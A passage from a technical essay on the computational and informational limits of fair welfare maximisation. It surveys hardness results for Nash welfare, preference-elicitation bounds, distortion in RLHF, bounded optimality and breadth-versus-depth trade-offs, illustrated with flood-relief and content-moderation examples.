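Lee's factor of 1.00008 is tiny, though. It rules out a guarantee of 99.995% of the best geometric mean, but not one of 99.99%. The best method known when he wrote guaranteed a factor of about 2.889, or 35% of the optimum, so his theorem left nearly the whole range between 35% and 100% undecided. Akrami and colleagues prove an even smaller factor, 1.000015, for items worth 4 or 5. An agency would hardly notice a loss that small, so these theorems alone give it little reason to worry.

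Other allocation problems are harder. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) deals with items that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like a boat and its engine. The proof builds cases in which any allocation close enough to the best one could be used to find a smallest possible set of guards.

Ratios can also lose their meaning when some items are burdens, such as night shifts. The worst-off person's value may be slightly above zero in the best allocation and negative in many others, and a negative value isn't a meaningful percentage of a positive one. For this reason, *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* considers only exact solutions in such cases.

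All of this depends on the items being indivisible. If the agency hands out fuel or money, it can give people fractional amounts, and finding the Nash optimum becomes a convex optimisation problem. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* credits this result to Eisenberg and Gale (1959).

### Decisions made in sequence

A flood lasts for weeks, and the agency has to act many times. Fan and colleagues model such situations as a multi-objective Markov decision process. The process has a finite set of states, and the system starts in one of them. At each step it picks one of the actions available and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The step also yields a reward vector r_t with one entry per person. Over a whole run, people accumulate

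G = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state and ignores how the system got there.

When the system maximises a sum of rewards, it can work backwards from the end. It finds the best last action in every state, then the best action before that, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, works because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the best way to continue from a given state doesn't depend on them. With a nonlinear welfare function, it can.

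Suppose one truckload is left, which can bring 4 units of welfare to the north village or 3 to the south. The sum always favours the north. Under Nash welfare, the answer depends on the totals so far:

| Totals so far (north, south) | Product after sending the truck north | Product after sending it south |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| 6, 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 6 × 4 = 24 |

The truck, the roads and the villages are the same in both rows, so a stationary policy has to treat the two cases alike and gets at least one of them wrong.

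Fan and colleagues show how large the loss can be. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The system must then choose one user to leave out, and everyone else receives 1. The best choice is to leave out the user who was already rewarded, so that everyone finishes with 1. A stationary policy's choice cannot depend on who that was, so it is right with probability 1/n. Any other choice leaves someone with nothing, which makes the Nash welfare 0. The expected Nash welfare of every stationary policy is therefore 1/n, which is 0.2 for five users and close to 0 for a large population, while a policy with memory achieves 1.

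The obvious repair is to make everyone's running total part of the state, after which dynamic programming works again. But if each of five people can have any total from 0 to 100, there are more than ten billion combinations of totals for every original state, and each extra person multiplies that by 101. (The learning method that Fan and colleagues propose, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps only the totals of the current run, and they don't claim that it finds the optimum.)

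Their proof that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard shows that no fast method can avoid the problem altogether. It turns any allocation problem into a decision process:

1. Put the m items in a row and make each one a state. The process starts at item 1 and always moves on to the next.
2. In every state, offer n actions. Action i gives the current item to person i.
3. When the system gives item j to person i, add u_ij to that person's reward and nothing to anyone else's.

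At the end of a run, each person has accumulated the value of the items they received. A policy that comes within some factor of the best Nash welfare has therefore found an allocation within the same factor, and Lee proved that finding such an allocation is NP-hard for factors close enough to 1. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a random policy does no better on average than the best allocation it sometimes produces. The proof doesn't account for discounting, but dividing the values of item j by γ^(j−1) cancels it.

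The constructed process is deterministic and has a short description. For 20 items and five people, it has 20 states with five actions each. The hardness theorem therefore applies even to the simplest kind of sequential problem, where the system knows every consequence in advance.

### Expected welfare and the welfare of expected outcomes

Averaging before rather than after applying the welfare function reversed the ranking in the coin-toss example, and the choice also affects how hard the search is. Fan and colleagues average afterwards, so they maximise expected welfare, E[W(G)]. Averaging first gives the welfare of expected outcomes, W(E[G]). For any concave welfare function, including every p-mean with p at most 1, E[W(G)] is at most W(E[G]) by Jensen's inequality.

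The problem becomes tractable if the system averages each person's welfare over the possible outcomes before combining it across people, because a chance of receiving an item then counts like a share of it. The items worth 5, 7, 8, 12 and 14 can't be split equally between two people, but if the agency tosses a coin for each item, each person's expected welfare is 23. This maximises both the minimum and the product of their expected welfare, and the system finds it without search. However, the actual results can be very unequal, with a 1 in 16 chance that one person gets all five items.

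Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this for any decision process with a fixed number of steps and known probabilities. They search over numbers q_h(s, a), each of which is the probability that the system is in state s at step h and takes action a. These numbers describe a real policy if the probability flowing into each state matches the probability of taking some action there, and that is a linear condition. The expected welfare of person i is linear in them too:

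V_i = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a q_h(s, a) r_i(s, a)

Maximising the sum of the V_i is therefore a linear program. For egalitarian welfare, Mandal and Gan maximise a number t subject to every V_i being at least t, which is also a linear program. For Nash welfare, they maximise Σ log V_i. This function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and polynomial-time methods can approximate the maximum to any desired accuracy.

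With 50 steps, 100 states and ten actions, the system has 50,000 numbers to choose, however many people the plan affects. A million people would add a million constraints or logarithms, which makes the program large but keeps it polynomial. But Mandal and Gan note that if n people also make decisions, each choosing among A actions, the system has to consider A^n joint actions at every step. Twenty people with two options each have over a million joint actions.

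An objective isn't right just because it is easier to optimise, but calculating Nash welfare for each outcome and then averaging has a separate drawback. Suppose the agency has one dose of medicine for two people, and whoever misses it scores zero. Expected Nash welfare is then zero whatever the system does, so it gives no reason to prefer a fair lottery to favouritism. The Nash welfare of expected outcomes is highest under the fair lottery.

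The choice matters less when a system makes many small, independent decisions, because luck tends to average out. If it tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets each of 10,000 items worth 1, both will usually end up within 2% of 5,000. The system could then solve the easy problem and lose very little on the hard one.

### The difficulty of prediction

All the results so far assume that the system knows what its actions would do, or at least the probability of each outcome. Working out those probabilities can itself be intractable. Stenseke discusses Bayesian networks, a common tool for reasoning about uncertain causes. A Bayesian network has a node for each variable, such as heavy rain or a failed dam, arrows from causes to effects, and a table at each node that gives its probabilities given its direct causes. To calculate how likely the dam is to fail given certain sensor readings,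 the system may have to combine information from all over the network.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Some nodes are coin tosses that fill in the puzzle at random, others record whether each rule holds, and a final node is true only if every rule holds. The probability that the final node is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether such puzzles have solutions was the first problem proved NP-complete.

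Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. An estimate that is always right to within a factor of two would still distinguish zero from every positive number, so it would solve the puzzle. Simulation gives a weaker kind of accuracy. With 10,000 simulated floods, the system can usually estimate a probability to within one percentage point, but this fails when a forecast depends on rare evidence. If a pattern of sensor readings appears in one simulated flood in a billion, 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no example of it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

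Stenseke also lists conditions that make inference easy. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before, the number of steps grows as nv² for n variables with v possible values each, so 1,000 variables with ten values take roughly 100,000 steps. Networks that are nearly tree-shaped are also manageable, and polynomial-time approximation is possible if no conditional probability is too close to zero. Designers can simplify a network until it meets one of these conditions, but Stenseke warns that the simplified network may misrepresent the causes.

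Finding the best action is harder still when information is incomplete. Suppose the agency sees only whether one river gauge reads high or low each day. A full policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of readings, and 60 days allow more than a billion billion sequences. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class of problems, PSPACE, contains all of NP, and most specialists believe that it is larger. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no method can solve every case even with unlimited time.

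Stenseke's most extreme example of hard approximation is the restless bandit, which he illustrates with a kindergarten that has fewer babysitters than children. The manager must keep choosing whom to watch while the unattended children get into mischief. A relief agency with fewer teams than villages faces a similar problem, since conditions change in the villages that no team is visiting. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that just telling whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. That rules out every approximation ratio, even 1%, because a method that guaranteed 1% of the optimum would earn a positive reward whenever the optimum was positive, and so would answer that question.

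Even checking a finished plan can be hard. Stenseke cites work by Felix Lindner and colleagues on ethical tests for plans with many steps. A machine can tell in linear time whether a plan contains a forbidden act, because it only has to read through the plan. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, because a plan passes only if no other plan could have led to a better result.

Most of these prediction problems are as hard when the plan affects one person as when it affects a million. Adding people makes forecasting harder mainly when they react to the plan and to one another. The system then has to find an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Stenseke reports that for some games with private information, it is NP-hard to tell whether a simple equilibrium exists.

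### What the theorems exclude and what they leave open

An NP-hardness theorem rules out a method that is both fast and exact in every case, and faster hardware doesn't change this. Each extra action doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the computing power lets an exhaustive search handle only one more action in the same time, 61 instead of 60. To divide one more item among five people in the same time, the agency needs a machine five times as fast. With doubled computing power, a method whose running time grows with the square of the input size can handle 41% more input, and a linear method can handle twice as much.

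A system doesn't have to search exhaustively to solve an NP-hard problem exactly. To split 60 numbers into two groups with equal sums, it can divide the list into two halves of 30 and calculate the 2^30 possible subtotals of each half, about a billion. It then sorts both lists of subtotals and looks for one from each that together make half the overall total. This takes minutes on a computer with enough memory, while checking all 2^60 combinations would take decades. The running time is still exponential, but each doubling of computing power now lets the system handle about two more numbers instead of one, provided that the memory grows as well.

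Many realistic cases are also much easier than the worst ones. For example, twenty items with random whole-number values between 1 and 100 can be divided between two people in about a million ways, but there are only about a thousand possible differences between the total values of the two shares. If the total value of all the items is even, there are typically more than a thousand equal splits, and a search soon finds one. The hard cases have values with so many digits that equal splits are rare or don't exist, and no agency measures welfare that precisely. Kidney-exchange programmes also routinely find optimal solutions to NP-hard matching problems.

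How much a system loses by missing the optimum depends on the problem. In the five-item example, no equal split is possible, and a division of 22 and 24 leaves the worse-off person 1 unit below an equal share. Lee's theorem concerns losses of less than 0.01%. But a relief agency facing a worst-case restless bandit could achieve nothing where a better policy would have achieved something, and no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to prevent this unless P = PSPACE.

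## Bounds on the information that must be gathered

A machine with unlimited processing power could search every combination of relief projects, but it would still have to find out what people value. It usually does this by asking questions such as "which of these two outcomes is better?" The information it must gather is measured by the number of questions, or by the number of bits that people must communicate, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Lower bounds on either number hold whether or not P equals NP, and faster hardware doesn't reduce them.

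### Two people with arbitrary preferences

Suppose the system assumes only that people's utility functions are monotone, meaning that more of any dimension never makes a person worse off. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two people and d dimensions, any procedure that finds an outcome with the highest total welfare needs 2^Ω(d) bits of communication in the worst case, even if it may fail a third of the time. The exponent Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d, so the number of bits grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the assumption is far too weak to keep communication manageable when there are many.

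With ten dimensions, for example, there are 252 packages that provide the same amount of each of five dimensions and none of the other five. No package is at least as good as another on every dimension, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how a person compares them. Each of the two people may value any set of these packages at 1 and the rest at 0. The proof limits the possible outcomes so that everything except these packages is worth 0 to both people. Total welfare can then reach 2 only if both people value some package at 1.

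A procedure that finds the best outcome therefore reveals whether the two lists of acceptable packages overlap. Communication theorists proved in the early 1990s that if two people each hold an arbitrary selection from N items, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to N to determine reliably whether their selections overlap. Here N is the number of ways to choose half the dimensions, which is 252 for 10 dimensions, 184,756 for 20 and about 1.2 × 10^17 for 60.

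Accepting an approximate answer can reduce the information needed, but only if the guarantee is no more than half the maximum welfare. If one person names an acceptable package, choosing it achieves at least half. Total welfare can only be 0, 1 or 2, so any higher guarantee would require finding a package that both people accept whenever one exists.

The bound depends on the number of possible outcomes and on how much the system can assume about people's preferences. If officials have drawn up 100 plans, each person can rate all 100. The information required becomes exponential when the system may design its own plans and can't assume any pattern in what people want.

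### What linear weights save

If a person's welfare is a weighted sum of d dimensions, d weights fully describe their preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that learning these weights still takes Ω(d log(1/ε)) questions per person, where ε is the largest permitted error in the value of any outcome.

The proof counts possible answers. At least about (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights differ so much that no single estimate is accurate enough for any two of them. A person can prefer either outcome or call them equal, so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q sequences of answers. If there are fewer sequences than sets of weights, at least two of these sets would produce identical answers, and the system's estimate would be too inaccurate for at least one of them.

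With ten dimensions, making the estimate ten times more accurate multiplies the number of distinguishable sets by a billion but adds only about 19 questions to the bound. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the bound, whereas it would square a bound that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In return, the system must assume that the dimensions don't interact. However many questions it asked, it would misrepresent the preferences of someone for whom no amount of income makes up for a health score of zero.

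The bound applies to each person, but an agency that only wants average weights doesn't have to question everyone. With a random sample of 1,000 people, it can usually estimate each average weight to within about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the size of the population. These averages are enough if everyone is judging the same outcomes and the agency adds up their utilities, but not under egalitarian welfare, which depends on the worst-off person, because the sample may not include that person.

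### Cutting planes, then sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues also give an algorithm for learning one person's linear weights. Its cutting-plane phase narrows the range of possible weights, and its sieving phase finishes the job if necessary:

1. The system starts with every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.
2. It calculates a central point of this set and constructs two hypothetical outcomes that would be equally good under the central weights. The person says which is better, and the system discards all the weights that contradict the answer.
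3. After T questions, it measures how wide the remaining set is. If the set is narrow enough, the system returns the central weights and stops.
4. Otherwise, it covers the space of outcomes with a fine grid of candidates. The outcomes are vectors of length 1, and the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding their favourite candidate reveals the weights.
5. It draws a small random sample of candidates, which the person ranks through pairwise comparisons. From this ranking and the earlier answers, it works out which other candidates cannot beat the best one in the sample, and discards them. On average, at least half of the candidates go in each round.
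6. When only a few candidates are left, the person compares them directly.

With two dimensions, health and income, the central weights are 0.5 each, and the system might ask whether someone prefers the outcome (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.8). Someone who prefers the first must put a weight above 0.5 on health. If every answer halves the range of possible weights, ten answers reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original width.

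The expected number of questions is at most

O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))) + T

where O means "at most in proportion to". The system's designers know this bound before anyone answers a question. The cutting-plane phase alone has no such bound and can stall, so its only guarantee comes afterwards: once it stops, the width of the remaining set limits the error. In simulations with six dimensions, though, cutting planes needed at most about 50 questions, while sieving alone needed more than 100 at high accuracy. The combined algorithm needed fewer than either, and real participants in a study of heart transplants answered about 40 on average. The advance bound is less useful for planning a survey than it may seem, because it is an average over the algorithm's random choices and omits a constant factor.

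An earlier method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik needs O(d log(d/ε)) questions, which is close to the lower bound. In the simulations, it used about as many questions as the combined algorithm, but the combined algorithm's estimates were 30% more accurate when answers contained errors.

The formal guarantees assume that people never answer wrongly, since a single mistake can make the system discard the true weights for good. If every answer is right to within some margin δ, the system can loosen each cut by δ and keep the true weights in the set. Sieving is more sensitive to errors because it deduces new comparisons by adding multiples of old ones, which also adds multiples of their errors. If the multiples total B, the errors can reach Bδ. The system can refuse deductions with a large B, but it may then discard fewer candidates per round, and the bound on the number of questions no longer follows.

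### Agreement among many people and objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. In its model, N agents consider M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. Every agent has some private information and a prior, the set of probabilities it starts from. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective, the values that any two agents expect differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

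Nayebi proves that some cases need at least Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, and that agents with unlimited computing power can always agree after

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages. The term containing D comes from letting agents start with different priors. Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents with the same prior need only O(1/(δε²)) messages, however many states there are. Without that assumption, Nayebi's agents first talk until some common prior would fit all their beliefs, which can take a number of messages proportional to N²D for each objective. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, D is more than a billion billion. But D appears in a lower bound only under extra conditions, including that no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply and that the agents establish a common prior in one particular way.

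The factor N² in the lower bound looks too high. The proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives each agent a private number and makes the objective proportional to the sum of these numbers. It shows that any two agents must exchange about log(1/ε) bits, then multiplies by the number of pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. Everyone could send a rounded number to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends back the total. For a million people, ten objectives and an ε of 0.01, this takes less than 100 megabytes, while counting pairs gives about four terabytes. Each agent does have to reveal about log(1/ε) bits per objective, so the objection doesn't rule out a lower bound proportional to MN, the number of objectives times the number of agents.

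Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should settle on a small number of objectives. However, the lower bound is linear in M, so the bound for ten objectives is only ten times the bound for one. It grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does. The proof also treats the objectives as unrelated, so that learning about one gives no information about the others. Finally, a welfare-maximising system does not need people to agree, because it can learn each person's weights and add up their utilities while they continue to disagree.

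For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on his protocol's running time is exponential in D, but other methods could be faster. He also proves that any protocol of the same type, in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, can need about e^D samples when their priors differ by only about e^(−D). A difference that small matters only if it concerns a disaster, so Nayebi recommends that overseers deliberately look for rare, dangerous states instead of checking all states evenly.

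### Distortion

Comparisons show which outcome a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns vote between plans X and Y, and X wins by 51 to 49 in both:

| | 51 people's utility from X and Y | 49 people's utility from X and Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.051 | 0.49 |
| Town 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.049 |

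The votes are identical in both towns, but Y produces almost ten times as much welfare as X in Town 1 and about a tenth as much in Town 2. Any deterministic rule that uses only the votes must choose the same plan in both towns, so it loses about 90% of the achievable welfare in one of them.

Distortion measures this loss as the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility a method obtains, so a method with a distortion of 1 loses nothing. Tossing a coin between X and Y keeps the ratio below 2 in both towns. With m options, however, the distortion must grow at least in proportion to √m, even if the method can randomise and everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

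Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that inconsistent answers can reduce this loss. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the person's utility and β measures how decisively people answer. At β = 5, someone who gains 0.1 from the better plan picks it 62% of the time, and someone who gains 1 picks it 99% of the time. X now gets about 32% of the votes in Town 1 and 69% in Town 2, so the majority is right in both. Random errors make it harder to learn one person's weights, but across a population their frequency carries information about the strength of preferences.

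This information is incomplete. A gain that is ten times larger moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%, so populations with different average utilities can still produce the same frequencies. If each person answers only one question, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, which means that no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. The bound rises with β because more decisive answers reveal less about strength. If the system could instead put the same questions to each person many times and keep everyone's answers separate, it could learn how strongly each person feels and avoid the loss.

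These results apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's answers, as if they came from one person, and trains the model to score highly on it. Its distortion is at least about β when training can change the model in any way. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can also be unlimited for a fixed β, depending on how the developers choose the pairs that people compare.

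Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about β/2 with or without the restriction, which matches the lower bound. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, also discusses a measure that considers only the populations that could have produced the observed comparisons. This measure can give a more favourable figure than the worst case over all populations, because the data may rule out the worst ones.

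### When alignment becomes a linear problem

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that maximising utilitarian welfare reduces to a linear problem, which seems to conflict with these bounds. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, each described by a list of features. The model's impact is a vector of the average amount of each feature its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. If everyone's utility is linear in the features, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Total welfare is then linear in the vector too, and the set of achievable vectors is convex.

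The solution is to average everyone's weights and choose the option that scores higher on those averages. Suppose two people have weights of (3, 1) and (1, 2) on health and income, which average to (2, 1.5). An option that offers one more unit of health and one less of income than its rival scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 higher, so the model chooses it. The first person gains 2 and the second loses 1. Designers can also limit how much any individual loses, since this only adds linear constraints on the impact vector.

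Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the mix of choices presented to the model is fixed and doesn't depend on its earlier decisions. Their method starts from weights that somebody has already estimated, so the theorem doesn't cover the effort of asking people. The weights must also be on a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that scale comes from how consistently people answer, so a person who answers carelessly gets smaller weights and less influence than a careful person with the same interests at stake.

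The assumption of linearity still allows for interactions, such as having both a boat and an engine, because designers can add features for them. But the system must learn a weight for each added feature. Ten yes-or-no attributes that can interact in any way need 1,024 features, which raises the minimum number of questions per person roughly a hundredfold.

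## Formal models of a decision maker with a fixed computing budget

Searching for a plan, forecasting its effects and asking people about their values all take time, and a flood agency may have to act within a day. Several formal models describe what a decision maker should do when it can't finish the ideal calculation in time.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying agents with limited time and ability to deliberate, a subject he called bounded rationality. In his model of satisficing, a decision maker sets an aspiration level in advance and stops at the first option that reaches it. With an aspiration level of 90, the agency would consider relief plans one by one and adopt the first to score at least 90, even if a later plan would have scored 120. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian accept satisficing as a description of how people and firms behave, but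 they don't think it provides a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

Their alternative, bounded optimality, compares whole programs instead of single decisions. A chess program that finds the perfect move 10^50 times too late loses on time, so the perfect move is the wrong standard for it. For a machine M and a task environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that M can run

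where V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l, including the effects of delay. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which produce answers worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. With a deadline in 6 seconds, the best program is the second procedure. If there is no deadline but every second costs 0.05, the third is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the third procedure alone is worth only 0.21, because 70% of the time it won't finish. Running all three from fastest to slowest is worth 0.25.

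Under bounded optimality, a machine's designers do the hard thinking in advance, and they can spend months on a program that must answer in seconds. They can't compare every program, because even an eight-megabyte memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Russell and Subramanian prove optimality only for simple programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures.

### The value of further computation

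A system can also decide while it is running whether to keep thinking or to act. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation for this purpose. When benefits and costs simply add up, it is

EVC = (expected welfare of the action chosen after more thinking − expected welfare of the best action now) − cost of the delay

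and the system should act once no further computation has a positive value.

Suppose plan X is certain to produce 100 units of welfare, while plan Y produces 120 with probability 0.4 and 90 otherwise, for an average of 102. An agency that must act now should choose Y. An hour-long simulation would reveal Y's true value, so the agency would choose Y 40% of the time and X the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 100 = 108, a gain of 6 units. If the hour's delay reduces welfare by 4 units, the expected value of computation (EVC) is 2 and the agency should run the simulation, but if the delay reduces welfare by 7, the EVC is −1 and the agency should act at once. A simulation that is right only four times out of five gains 3.2 units, which is less than even the 4-unit loss from delay.

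Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the rule to emergency medicine. Their program, Protos, was used to determine whether a patient had a life-threatening respiratory problem that called for dangerous ventilation, or a minor reaction. They measured the harm of delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. As Protos ran, it narrowed the upper and lower bounds on the probability of the serious problem. When delay was very harmful, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When delay was less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, by which time the bounds proved that this recommendation was best. In the urgent case, the complete calculation would have led to the same choice, though Horvitz and Rutledge note that this doesn't always happen.

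*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the benefit of performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. Russell and Subramanian warn that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. The Protos system estimates the value of only one more increment of computation at a time, because an exact analysis could use up much of the time it was meant to save.

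The one-step shortcut can stop too early. Suppose X is again worth 100, and Y is worth 120 if a road and a pump both survive the flood and 80 otherwise. Each has an even chance of surviving, independently of the other, so Y averages 90. Checking only one of them can't improve the decision, because finding that it survived raises Y's average only to 100, the same as X. If each check costs 1 unit, the one-step rule therefore chooses X immediately. But an agency that checks the road, and then the pump if the road has survived, averages 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 100 = 105. The checks cost 1.5 units on average, which leaves 103.5, more than the 100 from choosing X immediately.

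Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, compared with the optimal rule. They also show that if each computation subtracts c from the total value, an optimal system's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Perfect information about the road and pump is worth 5 units, so if each computation subtracts 1 unit, the limit is five computations on average. In some problems a single run can go on much longer, because new results keep cancelling out earlier ones.

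### People, links and steps ahead

These rules determine when to stop thinking, but not how much of the world to think about. An agency could model every household and look a day ahead, or model a few districts and look a month ahead. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models this choice formally.

They begin with a graph that has a node for each affected party and a link wherever one party's situation can directly affect another's. At every step, each party's state changes according to its own previous state, its neighbours' states and the action taken. The welfare of the whole state s is a sum of terms for parties and terms for links:

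U(s) = Σ_v ψ_v(s_v) + Σ_(u,v) ψ_uv(s_u, s_v)

The link terms can represent relationships, such as harm from conflict between neighbours. The true value M* of a plan is the sum of γ^t U(s(t)) over all future steps t, where γ is again the discount factor. U can rank states by utilitarian welfare, or by Nash welfare if each party term is the logarithm of that person's welfare, but no sum of such terms reproduces the egalitarian minimum.

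A system with a limited budget can simplify in two ways. It can merge parties into groups, but it must then treat everyone in a group identically. It can also evaluate only the first H steps, where H is the depth. The breadth b is the number of nodes plus links that remain after merging. A breadth of about 1,000 can therefore mean 500 people in a ring, each affecting two neighbours, or only 44 people who all affect one another.

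Regret is the true value of the best possible plan minus the true value of the plan the system chooses. Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as a reduction in expected regret at a fixed budget, and focus on reductions from choosing breadth and depth better. To isolate these, they assume that the system has the correct welfare function and dynamics, and finds the best plan within whatever simplified model it uses. Those assumptions remove most of the difficulties with forecasting, asking and searching. They also make extra depth look safer than it is, because in practice forecasts become less reliable further into the future.

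### The trade-off between breadth and depth

Kanwal and colleagues propose a simple cost model for a budget B:

αb + βbH^p ≤ B

The first term is the cost of representing the parties and links, and the second is the cost of following them through H steps. With α = β = 1, p = 2 and B = 10,000, the condition becomes H² ≤ 10,000/b − 1, which gives these limits:

| Breadth | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
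| 10 | 31 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

With a fixed budget, increasing the breadth tenfold cuts the depth to about a third. At a breadth of 1,000, looking six steps ahead instead of three would take a budget of 37,000. How steep the trade-off is depends on p, which the model only requires to be at least 1. Following a single plan takes work proportional to bH, which corresponds to p = 1. The original budget would then allow 99 steps at a breadth of 100 and nine at 1,000.

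Large populations are still manageable under this formula. Even with p = 2, a billion basic operations, or about a second of computing, would let a system look 31 steps ahead at a breadth of one million.

The formula leaves out the number of plans the system has to compare. Kanwal and colleagues include a factor for search in their general definition of cost, but drop it to isolate the effect of breadth and depth. They acknowledge that this factor can be exponential in the worst case, though it may stay polynomial if interactions are local enough. Suppose people form a ring, and the system must decide separately for each of them whether to intervene. Under the simplified formula, the budget covers 2,500 people at depth 1, since 2,500 people and 2,500 links make a breadth of 5,000. If the system tries every combination of interventions, the same budget covers only nine people. Their breadth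 is 18 and there are 512 combinations, so the cost is 18 + 18 × 512 = 9,234. A tenth person would raise it to 20,500.

The inverse relation between breadth and depth applies to evaluating plans, but the hardness theorems mostly concern choosing among them. A system could therefore evaluate a plan well within its computing budget and still face an intractable search for the best one.

### How a short horizon reverses a choice

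Kanwal and colleagues illustrate regret with a small content-moderation problem. A social network has two extremists, two moderates and a connector, who is the only link between the two pairs. Polarisation starts at 1 for each extremist, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for each moderate. At each step, a person's polarisation becomes 0.9 times a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' polarisation, plus any effect of resentment.

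The platform can sanction any combination of the five people, once, at the start. A sanction immediately sets the person's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts the weight of their influence to a tenth. It also causes resentment, which adds 0.2 to their polarisation at the next step and fades by 5% a step after that. Welfare falls with the average squared polarisation and, to a small extent, with disagreement between neighbours. The discount factor is 0.9. All the values below are negative, so the best choice in each row is the one nearest zero:

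| Depth | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A system that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, and its regret is about 0.32. Compared with doing nothing, it achieves only 55% of the possible improvement. (By the paper's own formula, depth 2 should cover the starting state and two later ones, but the printed values include only one later state. Adding the missing step changes the figures to about −0.372 and −0.177, so the same choice wins.)

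According to Kanwal and colleagues, the short forecast includes the immediate benefit of cutting off the connector but misses the resentment that spreads from there. In their equations, sanctioning the connector also weakens its moderating influence on the extremists, who are more extreme than it is. When the platform sanctions only the extremists, the connector has 83% of the weight in the average that determines each extremist's next position. Sanctioning the connector too reduces this to 33%. Six steps later, the extremists' polarisation is about 0.57, compared with 0.31 when only they are sanctioned. The moderates are still better off, at 0.04 compared with 0.12.

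The choice reverses only when the forecast includes the sixth step after the sanction. Adding any earlier step leaves the choice unchanged, so a system that judged each extra step separately by whether it changed the decision would stop too soon. The one-step rule has the same weakness, as the road and pump example showed.

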